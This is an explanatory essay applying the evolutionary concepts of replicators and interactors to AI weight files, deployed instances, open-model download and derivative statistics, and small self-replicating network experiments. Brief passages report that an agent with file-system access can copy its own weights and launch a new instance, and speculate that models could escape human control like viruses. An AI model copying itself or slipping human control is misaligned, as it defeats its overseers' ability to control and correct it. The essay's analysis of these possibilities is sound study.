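# Replicators and Interactors Applied to AI Model Weights and Deployed Instances

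## What are replicators, vehicles and interactors, and what are the parts of a deployed AI system?

In evolutionary theory, a replicator is an entity that passes on its structure largely intact through copying. An interactor is an entity that meets its environment as a cohesive whole and so affects which replicators leave more copies. Genes are the standard replicators and organisms the standard interactors. Richard Dawkins, a British evolutionary biologist, introduced "replicator" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), along with "vehicle" for the body that carries replicators. David Hull, an American philosopher of biology, proposed "interactor" in 1980 as a better term than "vehicle". Both men wanted definitions that would cover more than genes and organisms, and other writers have since applied them to immune cells, culture and software. AI models are a natural next case. A model's weights, the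 learned numbers that fix its behavior, are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy exactly. The conversations and tasks that run on those weights start and stop in huge numbers and never have offspring.

### What the birds eat and what the cells copy

The peppered moth has a pale form and a dark form. The pale moths are hard to see on clean bark. When factory soot blackened the tree trunks of industrial England, the dark moths became harder to see than the pale ones. Birds ate more of the pale moths, and over some decades the dark form became common.

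Birds catch or miss whole moths, not individual genes. But a moth lives for only one season, and its new mixture of its parents' genes breaks up again when it breeds. The version of a gene (the allele) that makes wings dark persists across generations because cells copy it into eggs and sperm. In *The Replicator in Retrospect* (2000), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore assigns the roles in this case easily, with genes as the replicators and whole moths as the interactors. He adds a warning from Hull that such cases are a poor model for much of the living world, where many organisms reproduce without sex or in complicated mixed ways.

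### Dawkins on replicators and vehicles

In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins defined a replicator very broadly, as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001). In his 1976 book, he had stayed closer to biology and defined a gene as a piece of chromosome that could last enough generations to serve as a unit of natural selection.

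A successful replicator has longevity, fecundity and copying fidelity. Dawkins used "longevity" mainly to mean that the type survives as copies. A gene's sequence lasts, even though no single molecule of DNA lasts long and the gene loses half of its old material each time it replicates in a dividing cell. Fecundity is the rate at which copies appear, and fidelity is how closely they match the original.

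These marks explain why Dawkins settled on short stretches of DNA. When eggs and sperm form, paired chromosomes swap segments, and a long stretch is more likely than a short one to end up in pieces. If there were sex but no such swapping, he wrote, the whole chromosome would be a replicator, and in a species without sex the whole genome would be. He never extended this to the organism. Sex takes organisms apart every generation, and an organism generally cannot pass on changes in its own structure. A moth that loses part of a wing has offspring with whole wings, whereas a mutated gene gives rise to mutated copies. (Biologists have since found some changes outside the DNA sequence that do pass to offspring, so the rule has exceptions.)

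A replicator does not have to copy itself to meet the definition. A text that people photocopy qualifies, for example, because copies of it are made. The geneticist Richard Lewontin correctly objected to calling genes "self-replicating", because a complex machinery of proteins makes new genes using the old ones as models. His objection is to the word "self", and genes still count as replicators because they are copied.

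Dawkins also drew two independent distinctions among replicators, which the philosopher of biology Elisabeth Lloyd sets out in the 2017 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005). An active replicator has some causal influence on its own chance of propagation, while a passive one has none. For the passive kind, Dawkins had in mind DNA that the cell never transcribes and that has no effect on the body. A germ-line replicator is the potential ancestor of an indefinitely long line of copies, and a dead-end replicator is not. The DNA in a chicken's egg is germ-line and the DNA in its wing is dead-end, though the two may have the same sequence. They differ in position, and only the DNA in the egg has a route to a later generation. Dawkins cared most about replicators that are both active and germ-line, since he expected the adaptations of living things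 to be adaptations for preserving them.

A dead-end replicator can still undergo selection for a while. The immune system's B-cells mutate at a very high rate, and those that bind to an invader multiply, so the antibodies match the invader better as the infection goes on. These improvements are lost when the body dies, except for some immune machinery that mothers of certain species temporarily pass to their offspring.

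Dawkins used the word "vehicle" for a relatively discrete entity that houses replicators and can be regarded as "a machine programmed to preserve and propagate the replicators that ride ...". The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing Dawkins, gave the bodies of dogs, fruit flies and people as typical vehicles. Dawkins thought less and less of the idea over time. He came to treat traits as separable from the bodies that bear them, so that a spider's web is as much an effect of the spider's genes as its legs are. In 1994 he wrote that he had coined the word "not to praise it but to bury it".

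### Hull on interactors and selection

Hull was responding to a dispute over what the unit of selection is. Dawkins had argued that organisms and groups, like clouds or dust storms, are too fleeting to be units of selection. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould replied that genes could not be units of selection either, because selection acts on whole organisms and not directly on single genes. On Godfrey-Smith's reading, the two sides agreed that evolution by selection needs both something that carries structure across generations and something whose success or failure in the world makes a difference, but they stressed different parts of this requirement.

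In 1980 Hull defined a replicator as "an entity that passes on its structure directly in replication". He defined an interactor as an entity that interacts directly, "as a cohesive whole", with its environment in such a way that replication is differential, so some replicators leave more copies than others. Selection is then a process in which "the differential extinction and proliferation of interactors" causes the differential perpetuation of the replicators that produced them.

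The definition of selection requires two causal links. The replicators must help to produce the interactors, and what happens to the interactors must change how many copies the replicators leave. If birds ate dark and pale moths at the same rate, the moths would still meet the birds and the alleles would still replicate, but there would be no selection on color. Hull reworded his definitions in 1988 so that a replicator passes on its structure "largely intact in successive replications", which allows for some copying error, and the interaction must cause the difference in replication.

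A moth is both a vehicle and an interactor, but the two terms mean different things. A vehicle has to house its replicators and develop under their direction, as a body grows from an embryo. Hull's definition of an interactor doesn't specify its size or how it is connected to the replicator. An interactor may be a gene, a chromosome, a sperm cell, an organism, a beehive or perhaps a species.

The looser definition also lets one entity play both roles. Some stretches of DNA (transposons) spread by inserting themselves at new places in the genome, and some alleles get into more than the expected half of the eggs or sperm. This DNA replicates, and its own interactions with its surroundings affect how often it does so, though it would be odd to call it its own vehicle. Hull also counted an asexual organism as a replicator, because it passes on its whole structure nearly unchanged, but Dawkins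 disagreed and counted only its genome.

The phrase "cohesive whole" is the weak spot in Hull's definition. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson complained in 1994 that it is too imprecise to settle cases with several candidate interactors, and Godfrey-Smith agrees that it is hard to apply there. Lloyd, in the 2024 revision of her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, answers that biologists already have statistical methods for such cases. Roughly, they check whether a group's traits still predict its members' success after allowing for the members' own traits. Separately, Godfrey-Smith doubts the replicator concept and has argued that evolution by selection can happen without replicators.

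### Lloyd's four questions

Lloyd's own contribution was to show that people who argue about "the unit of selection" are often answering different questions. She separates four:

- What interacts with the environment so that replication is differential?
- What replicates?
- What benefits from the process in the long run?
- What shows the adaptations that result?

In the peppered moth example, the moth is the interactor and the allele is the replicator. It is harder to say who benefits. Maynard Smith illustrates the problem with the eye, which is plainly adapted for seeing, by asking for whose good it evolved. Dawkins answered that it evolved for the good of the replicators responsible for its development. In Lloyd's account, Dawkins's beneficiary must not only benefit in the end but also start the causal chain that leads to the benefit. Godfrey-Smith thinks that most of this talk is metaphor.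 He accepts that there are facts about which entities survived and spread because of a trait, and about which organisms see better for having eyes, but he denies any further fact about who "ultimately" benefits. His view seems the safer one to apply to machines, where the language of interests is even easier to misuse.

The question about adaptations is ambiguous because the word has two senses. In the loose sense, an adaptation is any trait that spread through selection, which includes the moths' dark wings. In the stricter sense, which Lloyd calls engineering adaptation, it is a trait that selection has built up over many rounds until it goes beyond anything in the original population. The beaks of Darwin's finches qualify, because selection over a long period gave them new shapes suited to particular seeds. Dark wings do not, because dark moths existed before the soot and selection only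 made them more common. Selection can therefore occur without producing a new design. Lloyd writes that the most common mistake in this literature is to find an interactor at some level and assume that there must be adaptations at that level too.

### The parts of a deployed AI system

A chatbot or an AI agent consists of separate parts with very different lifetimes, though it looks like one thing to its user.

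Training produces the weights, which are the billions of numbers in a model's network. A developer sets them more or less at random, runs text through the network, measures how badly it predicts each next piece of text, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, further training on example answers, ratings and practice tasks shapes how the model responds to people. The training program periodically saves all the weights to disk, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. One training run can produce many checkpoints, and the developer may release one of them or none. A checkpoint with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up about 200 gigabytes. Barring a hardware fault, a copy matches it bit for bit.

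To deploy a checkpoint, a provider copies the file to servers and loads it into the memory of specialized chips. A single loaded copy of a large model may need several chips. Engineers often call a loaded copy a "replica", but the resemblance to "replicator" is a coincidence. One loaded copy usually serves many users at once, using the same weights for everyone while keeping each user's text separate. In ordinary use the chips only read the weights, so nothing a user types changes them.

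An instance is one running use of the model, such as a conversation or an agent's work on a task. Its context is the model's current input, including instructions, earlier messages, documents and results from other programs. The model produces a short piece of text, the server adds it to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. The server caches intermediate results to save time. Two instances of the same checkpoint start with identical weights but differ in their contexts, their settings and the random draws that choose among likely next words.

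The context usually begins with a system prompt, a text in which the provider or a business customer tells the model what to do and how. It might be a few lines limiting the model to questions about a bank's accounts. The customer can rewrite it in a minute without changing the weights.

An agent also needs a scaffold, which is the program around the model that gives it prompts, memory, tools and a loop of steps. In an agent that repairs software, the scaffold passes a bug report to the model, and the model writes a command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the context and calls the model again, repeating this until the tests pass or the budget runs out. Tools are outside programs that the scaffold can call on the model's behalf, such as a search engine or an email service. Some scaffolds also write notes to a file and load them into the next session, which gives the agent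 a memory without changing the weights.

A persona is a recognizable character, with its own manner and stated values, that a model displays in its replies. It comes from tendencies that training leaves in the weights and that the system prompt strengthens or changes, and it is not a separate component of the system. The fleet is all the instances of one checkpoint that a provider serves at a given time.

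| Part | What storage holds | What runs | What disappears when a session ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Data, code and saved checkpoints | The adjustment of weights, normally before release | Nothing, since training is a separate process |
| Checkpoint | The weight file | Nothing until a server loads it | Nothing |
| Copy on a server | The same file again | Loaded weights, shared by many instances | Nothing; other users go on using it |
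| Instance | Nothing, apart from any records of it | The calculation for one conversation or agent run | The instance itself |
| Context | A transcript, if somebody keeps one | The current text and the cache | The cache, and the text if nobody keeps it |
| System prompt | A short text | One copy in each context | That copy; the original text remains |
| Scaffold | Program code and any memory files | The loop that calls the model | The state of the loop; code and files remain |
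| Tools | Separate programs and their data | Whatever the scaffold calls | Open connections; a sent e-mail stays sent |
| Persona | No file of its own, only tendencies in weights and wording in prompts | A manner in the replies | This one display of it |
| Fleet | The one checkpoint and its copies | All current instances | One member |

A session can leave more behind than the right-hand column suggests. Providers often keep transcripts, and a developer may use some of them to train a later checkpoint. In that case, something of the conversation reaches the new weights because people decided to use the transcript and paid for the training run.

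### The mapping to test

The obvious way to apply the biological scheme to a deployed AI system is to treat weights as replicators and instances as interactors. Engineers copy the weights. Users and test programs deal with instances, which succeed or fail at tasks. "Vehicle" is a worse word than "interactor" here. The servers hold the weights, but users don't deal with servers as such, and a hundred instances may share one loaded copy without any of them containing it.

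Jérôme Euzenat, in *Replicator-interactor in experimental cultural knowledge evolution* (2019), tried a similar mapping on much simpler software. His agents hold structured vocabularies and rules for translating between them, and they play games, such as identifying an object together. When a game fails, they revise the rules. He took the agents' knowledge as the replicator and their behavior as the interactor, but conceded that his replicator "does not replicate much". He also listed where the mapping fit badly: the knowledge does not create the agent, the agent itself controls the changes, there is no population, and nothing reproduces.

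Weights do better on several of these points. They come much closer to creating the instance than Euzenat's translation rules do to creating an agent, though an instance also needs hardware, software and a context. Engineers copy weights exactly and often. An ordinary instance does not change its weights, just as a moth does not change its genes, whereas Euzenat's agents rewrite their own knowledge after every failed game. The fleet is also a population of sorts, but its members all have the same weights, so any competition between weights must be between fleets or between checkpoints.

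Reproduction makes the comparison difficult. A moth that escapes the birds goes on to breed, and its breeding copies the allele. An instance ends whether or not it solves its task, and it leaves no descendants. Hull's definition requires the fates of interactors to affect how many copies of the replicators exist, though it does not strictly require interactors to breed. For weights, people would have to produce that effect, for example when customers return to a model that served them well and engineers then load its file onto more servers.

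## Are weight files replicators?

Under Dawkins's broad definition, a weight file becomes a replicator as soon as somebody copies it. So does a photocopied memo, so meeting the definition tells us little. His three criteria for a successful replicator (longevity, fecundity and copying fidelity) are more demanding, and weight files do well on all of them. Their copying fidelity is so high that it complicates the comparison with genes.

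### Longevity, fecundity and fidelity

Fecundity is the easiest of the three to count, at least for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers publish these weights mainly on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and data. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that the site has more than 2 million public models and that people copy them very unevenly. About half have fewer than 200 downloads each. The 200 most popular, or 0.01 percent of the total, account for 49.6 percent of all downloads.

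The most copied family is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. *The ATOM Report* (2026) put Qwen's cumulative downloads at 942.1 million by March 2026, about twice the 476 million of Meta's Llama models, which Qwen overtook in September 2025. In August 2026 Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads in six months, as Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Qwen had 153.6 million downloads in February, a rate that would give about 920 million in six months. Either the rate more than tripled or Alibaba counts downloads that the ATOM figures exclude.

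Download counts are also a poor measure of how many copies exist. The most downloaded model in July 2026, with 255.4 million downloads, was a small one that turns sentences into numbers for search programs. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, points out that such figures count retrievals of files. Automated systems inflate them, since a program that tests software may fetch the same model after every code change and soon delete it. The figures can also be too low, since a company can download a file once and load it onto a thousand servers. Closed models, whose weights stay with the developer and its cloud partners, have no public count.

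People also make altered versions, or derivatives, of open models. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March 2026. By August its count was 151,448, according to a passage that Constellation Research quotes, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of a derivative, because Hugging Face's March figure was above 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

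Hugging Face estimates that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average and peaks almost immediately after release. The weight file can last far longer, and its developer can't recall it once it is on thousands of disks. Whether a closed model survives depends on its owner. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It did not promise to keep them all in service, because the cost of doing so rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. A retired model such as Claude Sonnet 3.6 can therefore remain on a disk for decades while no server runs it.

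An archived model has longevity mainly in the sense that the individual copy lasts. Dawkins's first account of longevity included this sense, as the stability of the individual molecule, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The archived model's fecundity is close to zero, since it is copied only for a backup or two. The promise to preserve models covers every released model, so good and bad ones survive equally well in the archive and there is no selection among them.

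An archived weight file may still be copied again, so it is more like a seed in a seed bank than the dead-end DNA in a chicken's wing. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make past models publicly available again. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says Anthropic retired that model on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to all paying users of its website. Servers must therefore still load copies of it.

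Weight files can be copied with very high fidelity. A computer can check a copy by calculating a short code (a checksum) from all its bits and comparing it with the original's. If even one bit is wrong, the codes will almost certainly differ, and the computer can copy the file again. Human cells also proofread their DNA, but a child still has several dozen new mutations.

### Who does the copying

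A weight file can't copy itself. People decide to copy it, and servers and networks carry out the copying. Genes also rely on other molecules to copy them, as Lewontin pointed out, which partly answers the objection that a weight file doesn't replicate at all.

Viruses are a stronger example, because they rely on machinery that a different genome built. In *Darwin's LLMs*, a Substack essay arguing that natural selection already shapes AI, Turtel replies that viruses cannot reproduce outside a host, yet they evolve faster than most cellular life. Arend Hintze, who studies artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, goes further in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), noting that no known organism copies itself without help. Even humans need a mate and have to get essential amino acids from food.

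The reply works, because if borrowed machinery disqualified weights, it would also disqualify viruses. But an engineer compares several models and picks one, whereas a dividing cell copies its whole genome without selecting among its genes, and a virus uses its own molecules to make the cell copy viral genes. Grafted fruit trees are a closer match. Every Granny Smith apple tree descends by cuttings from one chance seedling in nineteenth-century Australia, and the variety spread because growers liked the apples. The Granny Smith genome is still a replicator, though human choice affects what kind of selection acts on it.

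Copying may not always require people, either. Hintze credits Pan and colleagues (2024) with showing that an AI agent with access to a file system can copy its own weights and start a new instance. Turtel thinks models could escape human control much as viruses may have originated, when pieces of a cell's genetic material mutated and gained the ability to move between cells. This is speculation, and biologists still debate the origin of viruses. An escape would change the machinery and causes of copying, but the file would remain the same replicator.

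### The whole file or a pattern inside it

Turtel thinks the replicators are the "specific traits and patterns of weights" that make a model more likely to be copied, not the whole model. He is following Dawkins, who treated the gene as the replicator rather than the organism.

Dawkins chose small units only because sex breaks up longer ones, and he was willing to count a whole asexual genome as one replicator. The geneticist R. A. Fisher had similarly treated the entire genome of an asexual organism as a single gene in 1930. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the biologist George Williams, whose work inspired *The Selfish Gene*, used "gene" in 1966 for "that which separates and recombines with appreciable frequency", so parts of a genome that never separate count as one unit.

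Ordinary copying of a weight file copies all the weights together. Suppose that a model writes excellent code and also flatters its users. Developers download it for the code, and every copy brings the flattery with it. The two traits spread at the same rate, although only one of them is the reason for the copying. Turtel may be right that particular patterns explain why people choose a model, but the cause of copying can differ from the thing copied. The dark color of a moth's wings, for example, explains its survival, while the cell copies an allele. It is also often impossible to say where one pattern ends and another begins, because a trait in a neural network usually depends on many weights, and the same weights contribute to other traits.

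Adapters split a model's weights into separate files. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged. A common type stores the changes to a grid of weights as two thin grids, and the model adds their product to the original grid. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, the thin grids might be 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent as many. People can copy the adapter and the base model independently, so by Williams's rule they are two replicators, though an adapter is normally useless without the base model it was trained on or a close relative.

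Merged models are harder to classify. A developer can merge two models of the same design by averaging each pair of corresponding weights. If a weight is 0.2 in one parent and 0.6 in the other, it becomes 0.4 in the child. Sexual reproduction also involves two parents, but it passes on alleles whole, whereas averaging keeps neither parent's number in this example. Other methods are closer to genetic inheritance. Some take entire layers from each parent. Others take two fine-tunes (versions that developers have trained further) of one base model and add both sets of changes to the base. If the two sets affect different weights, each passes to the child intact, so a pattern has moved from one model to another without the rest of its file.

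The best evidence on how often models are merged comes from *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, in which Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which were derived from which. They compare merges to sexual reproduction and find them considerably rarer than other ways of making a derivative. So most lineages of open models are still asexual, and for these Dawkins's own rule makes the whole file the replicator. Turtel's description fits adapters and some merges, and would fit more widely if merging became routine, which Laufer and colleagues think possible.

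### Is a quantized copy the same replicator?

Developers often make a large model fit on a smaller computer by quantizing it, which means storing each weight with less precision. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values, but a 4-bit weight can take only 16, so quantizing to 4 bits rounds each weight to the nearest available value, for instance from 0.137 to 0.15. This shrinks a 200-gigabyte file to about 50 gigabytes. Almost every weight changes, and the lost detail can't be recovered, yet the model usually behaves much as it did before. How closely depends on the model and on how severe the rounding is.

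The quantized file is a different string of bits from the original, but Hull requires only that structure be passed on "largely intact", and he doesn't specify that the bits are the relevant structure. Kim Sterelny and two colleagues proposed in 1996 that a process makes copies if its biological function is to conserve function, and that copies need to be similar only in the relevant respects. Quantization got its purpose from engineers rather than natural selection. If a purpose of that kind is allowed, a good quantized version counts as a copy on their view.

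It still seems better to treat the quantized file as a variant. Its size affects where it can run, and so how many people will copy it. Hugging Face reports that the average downloaded open model grew from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, and gives quantization as one of the two main reasons. If a difference between two versions changes how often they are copied, an account of selection has to distinguish them, even when they give users nearly the same answers. People also copy the quantized file bit for bit like any other, so it replicates in its own right.

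Quantized files rarely start lineages, however. Laufer and colleagues draw a 147-member family tree that begins with IBM's Granite 3.1. The base model has eighteen direct offspring, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantized versions. Only two of the eighteen have offspring themselves, and both are fine-tunes. People quantize a model to run it but go back to the full-precision file to build on it, so quantized files are mostly dead-end replicators, in the previous section's terms. They also make up a modest share of copying. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) classifies model downloads by type of derivation and attributes 4 percent to quantization, compared with 21 percent to supervised fine-tuning.

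### The trouble with perfect copies

Dawkins wanted replicators to have high copying fidelity because selection can't build on an improvement that is lost in the next round of copying. He did not require perfect fidelity, and evolution can't continue for long with it because exact copying produces no new variants.

Even without copying errors, selection can still act for a time on existing differences. Suppose two weight files start with equal numbers of copies, and each month the first file's copies double while the second's grow by half. After ten months, the first has increased 1,024-fold and the second about 58-fold, so the first makes up about 95 percent of all copies. Selection has changed the population a great deal, but as with the dark moths, it has produced no new design, because the population still contains only the original two files.

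Hintze argues that replicators tend to drift into this position if they can. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so lineages that mutate less leave more healthy offspring, and selection lowers the mutation rate even where a higher one would pay off in the long run. In organisms the rate never reaches zero, because better proofreading costs energy and because chance swamps very small advantages. A program that copies a file faces no such limit. Hintze lists five ways in which a language model might reproduce, and in the first of them the limit is already gone:

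| Way of reproducing | What the offspring inherits | Where variation comes from | Cost of one copy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The weights, exactly | Nowhere | A file copy | It replicates but cannot evolve |
| Retraining from a text genome | The text | Random slips in writing out the text | Training a small model | It replicates, selected parts adapt and the rest drifts |
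| Weights as the genome | The weights | Random changes by a program that the model writes | A file copy | It collapses, freezes, or improves a little and stalls |
| Teaching | The text and part of the parent's knowledge | Random slips | Billions of words or word-pieces and days of computing | The text survives almost exactly, the knowledge only in part |
| Copying and fine-tuning | The weights and a training text | Changes to the training text | One fine-tuning run | Hintze did not test it |

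### Breeding small models that make errors

To get variation, Hintze first had to avoid copying the weights. He used very small networks, with roughly ten thousand to 1.2 million weights, and trained each one to memorize a single text that is also a program. In a closed computing environment, the network writes out the text one character at a time. The environment then runs the resulting program, which builds a new network and trains it on that same text, so the cycle can repeat. The text is therefore both run and copied, much as a cell both reads and copies DNA. Mutations occur because the network chooses each character at random according to the probabilities it has learned, and so occasionally makes errors.

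Hintze followed the first lineage for three generations and took 20 offspring texts from each parent. In successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 were exact copies. The rest no longer worked, because nearly any change to a text that is almost all code breaks the program. He then added 1,027 characters of comments, which the computer ignores. A harmless error appeared in a comment, and all 20 offspring of that mutant inherited it. So errors could pass from parent to child if they didn't break the program.

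The next experiment was about selection. It started with a deliberately poor copier, of whose offspring only about 5.5 percent were exact. Each generation had 100 members, and each member had the same computing budget *B* of 40 trillion operations. It spent an amount *C* on its own training, and every offspring cost a further *R*, which was one trillion. The number of offspring was therefore

*k* = (*B* − *C*) / *R*, rounded down.

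The ancestor used 15.6 trillion operations for training and could have 24 offspring. The environment pooled all members' offspring and drew the next 100 members from the pool at random. Members that copied accurately did well because more of their offspring worked, and those that used less compute did well because they could produce more offspring.

The population nearly died out at first, with only 7 to 12 working members in generations one to three. After 16 generations, average fidelity had risen to 92 percent. Hintze traced the rise to two mutations. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two of the settings written in the text, and together they gave the network more capacity and faster learning. All 88 working members of the last generation carried both. In an earlier trial that rewarded only replication speed, a mutant that barely trained its network took over almost completely.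 Its offspring couldn't reproduce, so the population was extinct one generation later.

Selection thus increased fidelity, as the argument about mutation rates predicts, but it did not protect information that had no effect on a lineage's success. One lineage carried 100 facts of this kind. After 300 rounds, 26 of the lines containing them had mutated, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions about them correctly.

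Another lineage carried a table of 64 letters that controlled play in a simple game, in which an agent has to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Its training program deliberately varied those letters and left the rest of the text alone. The lineage reached a perfect score in 107 rounds. Useful variation was possible here because the program could safely change the table.

### When the weights are the genome

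In the next experiment, which is the most relevant to weight files, Hintze reversed the arrangement so that offspring inherited the weights directly. Each network had 10,761 weights and wrote text containing a program and a table for the block-catching game. The program copied the network's weights, altered a few at random and saved the result as the offspring. An error in the text could ruin one copying event, but only changes to the weights were inherited by later generations.

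He tested four mutation rates, from 1 chance in 10,000 per weight down to 3 in a million. An average copy has about one changed weight at the highest rate, while about 97% of copies are exact at the lowest. For each rate he ran 100 populations of 100 members, for up to 5,000 generations. He drew parents in proportion to their fitness, which was 1.2 raised to the number of game trials, out of 80, that they handled correctly. This selection is strong, since a network that handled 48 trials correctly would leave over four times as many offspring as one that handled 40.

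The ancestor handled 40 of the 80 trials, or 50 percent. At every mutation rate, the networks that still worked improved to an average of 57 to 60 percent and then stalled, and no population came close to a perfect score.

Most populations died out at the highest mutation rate. Copying code took up 1,430 of the text's 2,030 characters, so a mutation that changed the text usually damaged that code. The damage accumulated faster than selection could remove it. Biologists know this process from small asexual populations and call it mutational meltdown.

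Twelve populations at this rate survived by no longer mutating their weights. For 20 generations, every offspring had exactly the same weights as its parent. In nearly every working member, a small change had turned the instruction that mutates the weights into a comment, so the program went on copying but no longer altered the weights. This happened independently in all twelve populations. The change spread because a network that makes exact copies has no fatally damaged offspring. Hintze tried to prevent it by giving a fitness of zero to any offspring identical to its parent, but all 80 populations run under this rule died out.

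These results fit the argument about perfect copying well, but they come from tiny networks with a crude mutation method. One random process altered both the copying code and the game table, whereas the successful lineage had varied only the table. Hintze leaves open whether somebody could design a weight-copying replicator that avoids the problem. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the ancestral programs and ran the experiments under his supervision. The freezing is the most telling result because nobody designed it and the populations ended up doing what engineers already do with a weight file.

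Retraining avoids exact copies, but it is a poor way to reproduce a large model. Hintze used a language model with 0.6 billion weights, small by current standards, to train a blank network of the same design. The child trained for about two days on a powerful rented chip, using about two billion words and word-pieces that its parent had written. It learned to write out its genome text almost perfectly. On standard tests, though, it kept only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing, whereas copying the parent's file would have preserved all of it.

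### Where new variants come from

In the last row of Hintze's table, a lineage copies its weights and then fine-tunes the copy. He did not test this case, in which the lineage would also inherit and vary the training text. Developers do something similar every day when they copy a published file exactly, train the copy further on text they choose themselves, and publish the result. According to a Hugging Face count quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen alone gained roughly 180 to 210 derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. Compared with Qwen's downloads in February, that is about one new derivative for every 28,000 downloads. The ratio is very rough, but exact copying is clearly far more common than change.

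The changes aren't random in the way that copying errors in DNA are. Laufer and colleagues found that two fine-tunes of the same parent were more alike than parent and child. Random changes would have made the siblings differ more from each other than from the parent, because each would have its own set of accidents. Their makers must therefore often be changing them in the same direction. For example, derivatives tend to list fewer languages than their parents and to keep English. However, Laufer and colleagues compared the descriptive records on the models' web pages, which they call the models' DNA and which include license, task and languages. They did not compare the weights themselves, and siblings could look alike partly because the same software filled in their records.

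New weight files can come from fine-tuning, merging or quantizing existing ones, or from training a model from scratch, in which case the model inherits no weights. A file that people only copy can spread to millions of machines without evolving. Its descendants begin to differ in what they can do when somebody trains a new checkpoint, and selection can then act on those differences.

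## How does the performance of running instances change how many copies of the weights exist?

Selection can act on two differing checkpoints only if what their instances do affects how many copies of each file exist. Instances don't reproduce, so this effect has to come from people and other programs, mostly through their choice of which model to use.

### From a finished task to another server

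Suppose a software company pays for an AI agent to repair bugs. Each run ends with a patch that passes or fails the company's tests. After some weeks, the engineers notice that model A repairs more bugs per dollar than model B, so they send more work to A. A's provider sees traffic rise and loads A's weight file onto more servers, perhaps unloading another model to free the chips. The run that produced the first good patch is over by then, but its success has helped increase the number of copies of the weights it shared with every other instance of A.

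The last step depends on hardware as well as demand. Engineers measure a model's work in tokens, the words and word-pieces that it reads and writes. If one loaded copy can produce 2,000 tokens a second, and customers need 50,000 a second at peak, the provider needs 25 copies. If demand rises by a fifth, it needs 30. But if engineers also improve the serving software so that each copy produces 4,000 tokens a second, the provider needs only 15, so the number of copies can fall even while demand grows.

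*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this channel mathematically. In the model, AI instances earn resources such as revenue and attention, which lead to more instances. (An "instance" here is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so it is closer to a loaded copy than to a conversation.) The paper assumes that the channel exists and does not measure it, but the model shows how its effect depends on how accurately people judge helpfulness. People reward a helpful instance with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. The difference, 2*s* − 1, determines how much extra reward helpful behavior earns. It is 1 when people judge perfectly, 0.5 when they are right three times in four, and zero when they do no better than chance. Similarly, if the software company's tests accepted good and bad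 patches at the same rate, A's better work would bring it no extra copies.

Sometimes software chooses which model answers a query. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025 with a router, a program that analyzes each query and chooses which of two models answers it (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints*, 2025). Such a router acts before any instance has tried to answer, so the quality of past answers affects its choices only if engineers use that information to set its rules. A faulty router can also make good weights look bad. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reports that the router was down for part of the launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

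### How quickly use moves between models

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 300 models from over 60 providers, has a record of which models its customers choose. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) examined more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, focusing on the year to November 2025. Early in that year, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek handled over half of the tokens that went to open models. By the end of it, no open model handled more than a quarter of them. Chinese open models rose from as little as 1.2 percent of all weekly traffic to nearly 30 percent in some weeks. One newcomer, MiniMax, went from no use to substantial use within three months.

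But some users stay. About 40 percent of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in the fifth month, a much higher share than among people who started later. Aubakirova and colleagues think these early users had a task no previous model could do, and then built their systems around the first model that could. Some of DeepSeek's users left and came back a month or more later, apparently after trying the alternatives.

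If that reading is right, users are comparing the work of instances and switching to the models that do better. But Aubakirova and colleagues had records of times, models and token counts, not of prompts or answers, and publicity or price could produce some of the same patterns. OpenRouter's customers are also disproportionately developers, who probably compare models more carefully than most chatbot users.

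Token counts also rank models differently from download counts. DeepSeek's models processed 14.37 trillion tokens on OpenRouter during the year, against 5.59 trillion for Qwen, although Qwen is the most downloaded family of open models. This is probably partly because DeepSeek's main models are too large for most people's own computers, so people use them on a provider's servers. Neither count measures how many loaded copies exist, and providers rarely publish that number.

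### The replicator equation

Let *x* be a model's share of all serving copies, and let *w* be its growth factor, the number of copies next week for each copy this week. The model's share next week is

*x*′ = *x* · *w* / *W*

where *W* is the average growth factor of all the models, weighted by their shares. This is the discrete replicator equation. A model gains share if its copies multiply faster than average. It loses share if they multiply more slowly, even when their number is rising.

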